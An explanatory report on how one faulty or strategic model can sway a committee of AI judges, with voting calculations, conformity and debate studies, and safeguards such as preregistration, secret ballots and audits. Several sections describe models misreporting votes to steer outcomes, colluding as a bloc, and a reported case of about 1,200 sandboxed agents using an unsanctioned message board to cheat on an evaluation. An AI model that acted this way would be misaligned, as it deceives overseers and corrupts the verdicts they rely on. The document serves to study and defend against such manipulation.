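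## What one strategic or faulty model does to a committee

A strategic or faulty member can change a committee's verdict through its vote or through what it tells the other members before they vote. Only the effect of the vote is simple to calculate.

### The power of one ballot

When a committee with an odd number of members n decides a yes-or-no question by majority, a member is pivotal only if the other n − 1 members split evenly. Let k be half of n − 1, and suppose that each of the others votes yes with probability p, independently. Any particular even split, with k named members voting yes and the other k voting no, has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ. There are (2k)!/(k! × k!) such splits, so the probability that the remaining member is pivotal is

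(2k)!/(k! × k!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ.

The table uses p = 0.8. Its last two columns give the chance of approving a good change if every sound member accepts it 80% of the time.

| Panel size | Even splits of the others | Probability of each | One member is pivotal | Approval, all members sound | Approval, one member always votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0256 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
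| 9 | 70 | 0.00066 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The damage the faulty member does is its chance of being pivotal times 0.8, the chance that a sound member would have voted yes. A larger panel therefore limits the damage, but less so in close cases. If the others are equally likely to vote yes or no, one member of a panel of nine is pivotal 27% of the time. Premise-based voting also gives each member several chances to be pivotal. Suppose a panel of three votes separately on whether a change works and whether it is safe. If the other two members each vote yes with probability 0.8 and the votes on the two questions are independent, a member is pivotal on at least one question 54% of the time.

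*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports the votes of seven judges from seven providers on whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct. The judges did not see one another's answers, and they split four to three on 98 items. Each of the four judges in such a majority is pivotal, so on average a judge was pivotal on 9% of the items. The formula gives 6% for independent judges that answer "correct" 82% of the time, which was the panel's average rate. One reason for the gap may be that some items were much harder than others. The majority was right on 65.3% of the close votes and 85.5% of the rest, so the verdicts that a single judge could change were also the less reliable ones.

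### One voice in a discussion

Model 2's vote on safety makes no difference in the release example, but if the models exchange messages before voting, Model 2 can reverse the result by convincing Model 1 or Model 3 that the change is unsafe.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how easily this happens. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told them that other models had given a particular wrong answer and asked again. The table shows how often a model switched from its correct answer to the wrong one.

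| What the other models say | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority is wrong, one is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four do so and claim to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four do so with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

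Suppose Models 1 and 3 are right about safety, and each independently switches at the rate for a single wrong peer. Model 2 would then reverse the majority 21% of the time on questions like those in MMLU and 60% of the time on questions like those in GPQA. On a panel of nine, where four of the eight correct members would have to switch, the figures are below 1% and about 33%. These are rough upper estimates, because they assume that each member sees only the wrong model's answer. Lucky guesses also inflate the measured rates, since a model that guessed correctly has little basis for keeping its answer. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only correct answers that the model had kept after seeing one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

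Some models are much easier to sway than others. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned between 1.8% and 83.7% of a model's correct answers, depending on the model. More accurate models changed their answers less often, while size made no difference. Models were most likely to do so on questions whose answers they couldn't check, such as dates and numbers.

A model's conformity also depends on how many of the others agree with one another. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model answered alongside six others. Llama3-70B's conformity rate in one set-up fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the largest group of agreeing models shrank from six to three. Qwen2-72B, however, conformed more often when one of the six disagreed with the rest than when all six agreed. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people also went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of the critical trials, according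 to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which adapts the test for models.

Sounding sure does not reliably help a wrong member persuade the others. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, claims of certainty persuaded less than plain statements on all three tests, while a short reason persuaded slightly more. But *CRAwDAD* (2025) found that when two models debated questions about cause and effect, each was more often persuaded by the other's more confident arguments. In those debates the confidence came with a full argument, and the study could not tell whether the models responded to the stated confidence or to better reasoning. Even so, debate corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it was wrong and more than 90% confident.

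### Secret votes and debates

Discussion among judges can remove dissent while correcting few errors. Shu let the seven judges see one another's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning, then vote again, for three rounds. On the 291 items with usable answers in every round, the majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two items. The share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after a single round. Before the discussion, the panel made 24 errors, 16 of them with at least one dissenting vote. After three rounds it made 22 errors, all unanimous. One judge that had correctly spotted a bug withdrew its objection, citing the majority's view.

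The judges converged even without hearing arguments. Shu also asked them to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, and this alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. When the judges instead saw random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of those that changed their minds moved towards the random majority. Most of the changes of mind would therefore have happened anyway, but the displayed verdicts influenced their direction. A strategic member can use this when the first-round votes are nearly even, because one false verdict can tip the majority that the others see, and several of them may then follow it. Shu's figures come mostly from easier items, because the study dropped any item on which a judge failed to give a readable verdict, and those items were disproportionately contested.

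Other comparisons also find little or no gain in accuracy from debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents made their majority vote about one percentage point more accurate than their first vote for Qwen and Gemma models, with no clear gain for Llama. It also consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared debate with letting each model reconsider alone on 4,900 exam questions. The majority was right 77.35% of the time under both procedures, but debate used 57% more tokens. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that increasing the discussion rounds before the vote from one to ten slightly lowered the accuracy of a group of three.

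An average can hide both good and bad changes of mind. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that a single step by an agent towards a worse majority answer can wipe out the benefit of working in a group, while a single step towards a better answer can create it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but that doing so contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. A faulty member that helps create a wrong consensus therefore does damage that the group is unlikely to undo.

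### Speaking first and refusing to budge

When members speak in turn, only the first speaker forms its opinion without hearing the others. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested the effect of speaking order in groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairings of models and 798 multiple-choice questions. Each group debated for four rounds, then took a majority vote. *When Order Matters* measures influence by how often the debate ended with the stronger model's answer instead of the weaker one's, on questions where the two models had disagreed when answering alone.

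| | Stronger model's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model speaks first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Stronger model speaks last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

The stronger model alone was right 62.3% of the time and the weaker one 41.3%, so the debate helped in either order. But an orchestrator that lets the weaker models speak first doubles their share of the influence, from about 20% to 41%. This differs from the path dependence described earlier because the order of speaking changes the members' views. The advantage of going first may be specific to debates in which agents take turns. Xu and colleagues cite work on debates in which the agents answer independently, where views listed later in the prompt carried more weight.

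They also used prompts to make models more or less agreeable, with the stronger model speaking last. Making the stronger model less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Making the two weaker models less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Making the stronger model more agreeable lowered accuracy the most, by 5.1 points. A stubborn member therefore helps a group when it is usually right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker model to a debate could leave the group less accurate than if its members had never talked.

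A committee that requires consensus, unlike one that counts votes, may never reach a verdict, because any member can delay or block it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), eight honest agents tried to agree on a value in a group with one to four faulty ones. The faulty agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to an invalid value. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) recreated the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter gradually wins over the other jurors. The models played the dissenter convincingly, but the other jurors did not change their votes in response, and the jury usually hung. These jurors were playing characters, which may have made them harder to persuade than models that only answer questions.

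### Do models misreport for advantage?

The experiments so far show what happens when a member is wrong or obstinate. There is little direct evidence from committees on whether a model would misreport its judgment to get a better result. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that measured how often language models, in elections where they know everyone else's vote, find a false ballot that would get them a better result.

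Their own test would put models in 600 elections with five voters, half of them with a profitable false ballot. Each model receives one of four prompts:

- The sincere prompt asks it to vote according to its true ranking.
- The strategic prompt allows any valid ballot and tells it to get the best winner it can.
- The civic prompt reminds it that honest voting matters for collective decisions.
- The expert prompt casts it as a specialist in voting theory who must find the best achievable result.

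A voter that picked ballots at random would gain in 22% of the elections where a gain is possible, so a model would need to gain clearly more often than that to show any strategic skill.

Experiments in other settings suggest that incentives do not affect models in the way theory expects. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, eight models advised a decision-maker who had to choose a number. Each adviser knew the right number but had a reason to want one that was a fixed amount higher. Without further prompting, the models reported the right number plus that amount, so a decision-maker who knows this habit can recover the right number by subtracting it. Once told how many categories a strategic adviser would use, the strongest model worked out the theoretically optimal vague message 84% to 99% of the time. Using this strategy left the advisers worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons, because the decision-maker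 had already learned to correct for their bias.

A committee that averages scores doesn't correct for a judge that scores too high, whether deliberately or by mistake. If one of three judges adds a point to its score, the average rises by a third of a point, which can lift a paper over a pass mark.

Models can exploit a rule when they understand it. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents that misreported their preferences got better partners under the Boston mechanism, which satisfies as many first choices as it can before considering second choices. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off. The results don't show whether the agents misunderstood the rule or overthought it.

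Conversely, a strategy-proof rule does not guarantee honest reports. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran an auction in which bidding one's true value was the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, bidding between 75 and 100 for an item it valued at 90. Because misreporting offered no gain, most of these bids look more like imprecision than strategy, and a different voting rule would not fix that.

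### Goals and biases

A model's prompt can give it a reason to favour a verdict. This was true of the advisers in *Truthful AI Advisors*, and it is true of a reviewer whose instructions reward it for clearing the queue. An orchestrator can read the prompt and predict which way the model will lean, though perhaps not how far.

Goals from training are harder to identify because nobody wrote them down. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks might, for example, prefer to approve a release so that the task ends. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR wants AI companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones, focusing on what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

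A judge can also favor a verdict without any strategic aim, for example by preferring its own answers or the first answer it sees. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents graded one another's answers, and the scores changed with the order of the answers and with whether the graders could see who wrote them. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judges rated the same answer differently depending on whether the other answers they saw were right or wrong, and that some judges' ratings shifted in opposite directions.

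We can distinguish a member with a goal from a biased one by checking whether its reports change when they affect the outcome. Suppose Model 3 calls the change unsafe when its answer on safety helps to decide the release, but safe when the committee votes only on the release and its opinion on safety has no effect. That pattern suggests an outcome-oriented member, because a biased judge would give the same answer both times. The two prompts should differ as little as possible, since a framing effect could produce the same pattern. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a related design, in which each agent forms a belief before it learns how the platform will reward its report, so that researchers can compare the belief with the report.

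*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that deception is rational for a model when its goal may conflict with that of the people it works for, it has information they lack, and it knows about their oversight. Judges on a committee often have private information, since each judge alone knows what it concluded. Whether they have a conflicting goal depends on their prompt and training. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often models deceive.

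The guarantees of strategy-proofness depend on which of these descriptions fits the member.

| Member | Preferences that fit | What a strategy-proof rule achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Its prompt asks only for an accurate finding on each condition | Reason-oriented, or no preference | Lying brings no gain under premise-based voting |
| Its prompt tells it to keep changes it thinks are bad out | Outcome-oriented | Lying brings no gain under conclusion-based voting, but can under premise-based voting |
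| Its prompt rewards approval whatever it finds | It may want a verdict it believes is false | No protection, even in a majority vote on one question |
| It wants the committee to be right | A goal shared with the others | Honest voting may still not be its best choice |
| It is faulty or biased | No preference explains its errors | No effect on the errors |

A member with no preference counts as closeness-respecting, but misreporting can't make it worse off, so strategy-proofness gives no reason to expect it to report honestly.

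Even when members share a goal, strategic voting is a particular problem for committees that require unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring unanimity can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant, as *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) recounts. This is an extreme form of the reasoning about decisive votes described earlier, because a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, as *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains. A unanimity rule meant to make a release committee more cautious could therefore make it less cautious.

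### Members that act together

The chance that one vote is pivotal understates the danger if several members vote as a bloc. Suppose some members of a panel of nine always vote no on a good change, while each of the others independently approves it 80% of the time. The bloc decides the result if the panel would approve the change with the bloc's votes and reject it without them.

| Size of the bloc | Chance that it decides the result | Chance that the panel approves the change |
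|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94% |
| 2 | 14% | 85% |
| 3 | 34% | 66% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |

Three members acting together have about seven times the power of one, and they can act together without communicating. Copies of one model with the same prompt will often make the same mistake or adopt the same strategy, and models from different developers can share errors too. A joint lie like the one open to Models 2 and 3 depends on each trusting the other to go through with it. Copies might find this easier, because a model can predict a copy of itself better than it can predict a different model.

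Members can also coordinate through a channel that the orchestrator doesn't know about. According to the summary in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on an evaluation.

An auditor cannot tell secret messages from shared errors by looking at votes alone, since both make members agree more often than independent judges would. The auditor could rerun the same models on the same cases in environments that share no storage or network. If the extra agreement disappeared, that would suggest the members had been exchanging information, while if it persisted, it would point to common training or prompts. The auditor would need enough cases to rule out ordinary variation between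 runs, and a model that recognised the audit might behave differently.

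## Safeguards and what each one costs

A designer can protect a committee by limiting the orchestrator's choices or by limiting how much one member can influence the verdict through its ballot and messages. No single measure prevents every kind of manipulation, and some measures work against each other.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions and rules before seeing the case | Changing them to suit the votes | Slanting them from the start |
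| Let someone with no stake set the questions | Self-serving choices | Honest mistakes |
| Draw the order and the panel at random | Picking either for its result | Stacking the pool, or drawing again |
| Ask about the conclusion as well as the premises | Hiding a conflict between them | How to resolve the conflict |
| Show answers in both orders | Exploiting position bias | Wording, labels and false authorship |
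| Collect secret ballots before discussion | Following early votes | Guessing the other votes |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Lying about a premise | Members that want a false verdict |
| Require a supermajority, with a "no verdict" outcome | Narrow or contradictory verdicts | Blocking by a few members |
| Limit models from one family | Adding near-copies of a judge | Errors that families share |

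### Fixing the questions in advance

Dietrich's theorems show that almost no rule other than dictatorship protects a committee from an orchestrator who can choose among agendas. The theorems assume that the orchestrator can always ask any single question on its own. Publishing one agenda for all cases removes that freedom, so a committee can keep a vulnerable rule such as premise-based voting without letting the orchestrator exploit it case by case.

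The published document must specify the exact wording, the order, the judges, the quota, the tie-break, the treatment of missing votes and the number of runs. If it omits the number of runs, an orchestrator can rerun noisy judges until they return a favorable verdict.

Preregistration works because researchers commit to their analysis before the data exist. It gives less protection with a committee of language models than with a human one, because an orchestrator can run a released model on similar cases as often as it likes, find the wording that gives the answers it wants, and only then publish its procedure. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose committing to the procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

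The idea was tested on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models sorted peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a configuration that labelled at least 3% of them AI-written counted as a successful hack. In the second, models judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. The later day was lower about half of the time, so a configuration that picked it in at least 53% of cases counted as a hack. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, a hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 73.9% of cases for the first task and 72.7% for the second. In a preregistered trial, six of the seven configurations that hacked the older model failed on its successor, Grok 4.20.

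The second percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. A model choosing by coin toss would pick the later day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time, so 69% of lucky hacks would fail on the next model anyway. The protocol does block lucky hacks, but the second percentage doesn't show that a wording tuned to exploit one model loses its effect on another. The first task doesn't have this problem.

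A release committee can't wait months for a new model. It could use judges that nobody has tried on its questions, but then nobody has measured how accurate those judges are. Publishing the questions also has a drawback, because it tells all developers what the judges will check, including those who would rather get the judges' approval than fix the code.

### Disinterested setters and random draws

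Letting someone with no stake in the answer choose the questions removes a motive for steering the verdict but not the opportunities to do so, which are what Dietrich's theorems are about. But an outsider may know too little about the software to ask the right questions.

Evaluators can get some of the benefit by separating data instead of people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises them to adjust prompts on one set of test items and report results on another that they don't look at while adjusting. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final run. A release team could likewise tune its questions on old changes and never on the one awaiting a verdict.

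Drawing panel members at random limits an orchestrator's opportunity to steer the verdict. In the earlier example, two of ten candidate models favour a release, and an orchestrator that puts both on a panel of three gets the release approved. If it has to draw the three at random, it gets both in only 8 of 120 possible draws, or 6.7%. The orchestrator's next move would be to stack the pool. If it adds four near-copies of a model that favours the release, a random panel approves the release 38% of the time.

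The order of questions is harder to safeguard. Two of the six orders approve the release, so a random order would approve it with probability one third. Nobody could then choose the order for its result, but two identical changes with identical votes could get opposite verdicts. A developer allowed to resubmit the same change twice would have about a 70% chance of getting it approved at least once. Something other than the orchestrator also has to make the draw, or the orchestrator could redraw without anyone noticing.

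### Asking for the conclusion as well

Suppose the committee votes on whether the change works (a), whether it is safe (b) and whether to release it (c), and a program compares the results. Since the members accept the standard, the only possible conflict is that a and b pass while c fails. The order of the three decisions matters only in this case, so this one comparison detects every case where it matters. The comparison also catches a single model that accepts both conditions but opposes the release, which a committee that votes only on a and b would miss.

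If three independent judges are each right about each condition 80% of the time, and each condition holds half the time, the program flags about 3.8% of cases, or one in 26. Of those, 64% are good changes. Having a person review that many cases seems a reasonable amount of work. A pipeline without a human reviewer has to treat every flag as an approval or every flag as a refusal, which brings back the choice between premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

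The flag exposes an orchestrator's choice of procedure, but a member can prevent the flag by voting falsely. If Model 3 falsely votes no on safety, the committee rejects b and c, the results agree, and the change is refused with no sign of a conflict.

Judges that are allowed to report conflicting evidence sometimes do so when the evidence is clear. In *Cherry-pick Override*, adding this option as a fourth answer made the panel take sides on conflicting evidence much less often, but its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 95.0% to 78.0%. When one judge's report of conflict was enough to stop a verdict, accuracy on the clear claims fell to about two thirds.

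### Showing answers in both orders

An orchestrator can remove position bias from a comparison by running it twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares ways of supplying a model with retrieved documents, counts a win only when the judge prefers the same answer both times and records a tie otherwise.

Judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts differ, doubles the number of calls and can produce many ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three smaller models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that the two verdicts differed in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 76.2% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. A newer judge won't necessarily produce fewer ties. In *BayesJudge*, the verdict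 depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries with Claude Haiku 4.5 and for 329 with the older GPT-4o-mini. A tie is the right result in these cases, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order gives no usable verdict on that pair. But on a panel of three, two such ties leave the third judge to decide alone, unless the rules require at least two non-tie votes for a verdict.

When a judge scores one piece of work on a scale, the orchestrator can vary the order in which the rubric lists the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu and colleagues collected ten judgments of each item, either repeating one fixed order ten times or rotating the scores evenly through every position. Rotation matched human ratings better in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest position bias, and the other four were inconclusive. Rotation removes the bias mechanically,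 but the scores improve only if the bias caused much of their error.

### Ballots before discussion

If members vote without seeing each other's ballots, none of them can wait to learn where its vote will count, and early votes can't influence later ones. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured that influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and voted on them. The answer that got the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. A good answer tends to attract both the first vote and later ones even when votes are hidden, so only the difference of 13.7 percentage points reflects the effect of seeing the votes.

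Another safeguard is to hide from the models who wrote each answer. This lowered the rate at which GPT-5 voted for its own answer from 88.4% to 81.0%, the share of tasks its answers won from 40.9% to 29.8%, and the share of ties from 23.2% to 14.1%. These comparisons measured voting patterns, not accuracy, so they show that revealing authorship changes verdicts but not that it makes them worse.

Secret ballots don't stop a member that cares only about the verdict, or the orchestrator that collects the ballots, from steering the result. But the designer gives up very little by using them, since three rounds of discussion among Shu's seven judges corrected two verdicts out of 291.

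A committee can also hold its discussion after the sealed vote and keep the answers from before and after. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld (2026)* uses a more detailed record, in which each agent writes a private best estimate in every round as well as the answer it publishes to the group. A difference between the two reveals an agent that is hiding its disagreement. It wouldn't expose an agent that deliberately wrote the same false answer in both places.

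### Voting only on the conclusion

As Dietrich and List showed, conclusion-based voting prevents the manipulation that Model 3 used in the release example, but it can't stop a member from voting for a verdict it judges to be false.

A committee that votes on the whole question gives up its collective reasons and, in theory, often some accuracy. Splitting the question doesn't always make language models more accurate, though. In RAND's tests of automated grading, using a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points, while splitting the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Earlier comparisons of split and whole judgments gave mixed results, so a designer should test both on past cases.

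One compromise is to ask members for their reasons but not use those reasons to decide the verdict. A member then can't change the verdict by lying about a premise, and the developer still gets some feedback. The drawback is that members have little incentive to give accurate reasons, since the verdict doesn't depend on them.

### Supermajorities and vetoes

A supermajority high enough to rule out contradictory verdicts would prevent the three release models from reaching any verdict. Larger panels can still decide most questions under the same rule.

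Suppose nine models judge one condition, each right 80% of the time, independently. A simple majority is wrong 2% of the time. If either answer needs seven votes, the threshold that keeps verdicts on the release agenda consistent, the committee is wrong only 0.03% of the time but leaves 26% of questions open. Under a unanimity rule, allowing "no verdict" also weakens each member's veto. A lone objector can no longer force a refusal, but it can still send every case to a person, who may start approving cases unread if there are too many.

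A unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the voters share errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), panels of 16 votes predicted the results of A/B tests, which show users two versions of something to see which does better. Requiring all 16 votes to agree gave a verdict on only about 26% of tests. All 31 unanimous predictions came out the same when the researchers repeated the procedure, but that is not strong evidence of accuracy, because the 16 votes were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. A typical panel's unanimous predictions scored 0.34 for agreement with the real results, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

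Vetoes work well when the designer knows which way the judges lean. The 14 model validators in *Beyond Consensus* (2025) approved faulty output too readily. Across the six models whose output they checked, the largest error was 17.6% for the worst single validator, 14.8% for a majority vote, and 2.8% when four rejections were enough to block an output. Requiring ten votes for approval did slightly worse than the veto because missing votes counted against the output.

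The same rule would be harmful if the judges were prone to false alarms. It also makes attacks easier, because a note that falsely asserts a fault, like those that easily swayed judges in *Grounded but Not Immune*, would need to fool only four of the fourteen judges.

Majority voting has the opposite weakness, because it discards points that only one member noticed. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had panels of models assess other models' written reasoning. Keeping only the claims made by a majority of jurors gave the highest precision on every panel, so few of the surviving claims were false. But it recovered only 38 to 63% of the claims it should have found. That is a poor trade-off for security faults, which only one specialist may notice.

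### Limits on model families

A rule that admits one model per family prevents the orchestrator from giving Model 1 control of the panel by adding two copies of it. The rule does much less to make verdicts more accurate. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the standard formula, three judges from one family are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and three from different families about 1.8. At a correlation of 0.34, a panel would never be worth more than about 2.9 independent judges, however many families it included.

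Other tests also suggest that mixing models has limited benefits. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted that judges from the same family, or with the same style of prompt, would share more errors. The family effect was clear on one dataset, but ten judges were still worth only about 3.4 independent ones. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven families and together scored 72.0% on one benchmark, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, panels split evenly between two models did no better than panels that used only one model.

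A related rule, meant to prevent self-preference, excludes any judge that shares a developer with the model under review. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, applies this rule to a panel of three, which sometimes leaves only two judges. It takes the median of three scores but the mean of two. If the judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1. If one of the judges that gave 1 is excluded, the mean is 0.5, so the score depends on who built the model as well as on what it wrote. A reserve judge from a fourth developer would avoid the switch from median to mean, but would require an extra model.

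### Auditing the release verdict

Suppose premise-based voting has approved the release, and an auditor receives the three recorded ballots. The auditor can recompute the verdict under other procedures without calling a model. If a model would answer consistently, its answers to a and b determine whether it would say that a and b have the same answer.

| What the auditor recomputes | Release | Refuse |
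|---|---|---|
| The six orders of a, b and c | 2 | 4 |
| The premises a and b | 1 | 0 |
| The premises "a" and "same answer", or "b" and "same answer" | 0 | 2 |
| A direct vote on c | 0 | 1 |
| Premise-based voting with one model removed | 0 | 3 |

The quick check by Bredereck and Luo adds that each of the three models could have blocked the release by changing one answer.

The committee could report a verdict this fragile as undecided, because the judges' opinions fit an approval as well as a refusal, and the designer's choice of procedure determined the result. A developer who hears only "approved" would believe that the panel had settled the matter.

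A fragile verdict can still carry information. Under the assumptions used above for three judges, 64% of changes with this pattern of results are good. Approving them is the better bet if a wrong release is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a committee that published its rule beforehand has a principled reason to follow it. For most software that people depend on, a wrong release is probably worse than that, so "undecided" seems the right report wherever a person can look at the case. In a pipeline that must act at once, reporting "undecided" would have the same effect as refusing.

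The auditor also has to decide which alternatives count. In the panel whose members differ only in strictness, Model 1 accepts everything, Model 2 accepts only that the change works, and Model 3 accepts nothing. The panel refuses the release under all six orders and in a direct vote. But it would approve the release if it voted on whether the change works and whether a and b have the same answer, because Models 1 and 2 accept the first and Models 1 and 3 accept the second.

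Whenever three models give three different combinations of answers on two conditions, an orchestrator can make the committee adopt any one member's view in this way. A verdict stays the same under every possible reframing only if two of the three models agree on both conditions. An audit that tested every reframing would therefore declare most divided panels undecided and reveal little about any one of them. It makes more sense to count only defensible procedures that use questions on which the judges have a track record. The question about sameness fails that test. Even without it, the release verdict is fragile, because the direct vote contradicts the vote on a and b.

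Removing one judge at a time over a large set of cases shows how much power each judge has. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) did this with three judges that marked individual assertions as pass or fail. Whenever the two remaining judges disagreed, the absent judge's vote would have decided the result. This happened on a meaningful share of cases whichever judge was removed. The paper gives this as a reason to keep all three judges, but the same share also measures how often one faulty or strategic judge could have changed a result.

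Recorded ballots don't show how the judges would have answered under other wording or with the options in another order, so checking for those effects takes new model calls.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers some of these measures, mainly for evaluations that measure what models can do. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, advised independent evaluators to check model judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It also advised them to document how they combine results, since choosing a majority or an average changes what the evaluation measures, and to keep complete logs of the judges' work, which an audit like the one above would need.

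The Network calls preregistration best practice and says evaluators may consider using several judges or rubrics. It doesn't ask for secret ballots, random panels or limits on model families, and evaluations of AI agents are outside its scope.

The US standards agency NIST has taken a similar approach. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. The Network, which built on that draft, also points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A committee's verdicts can be reproducible and still be wrong.
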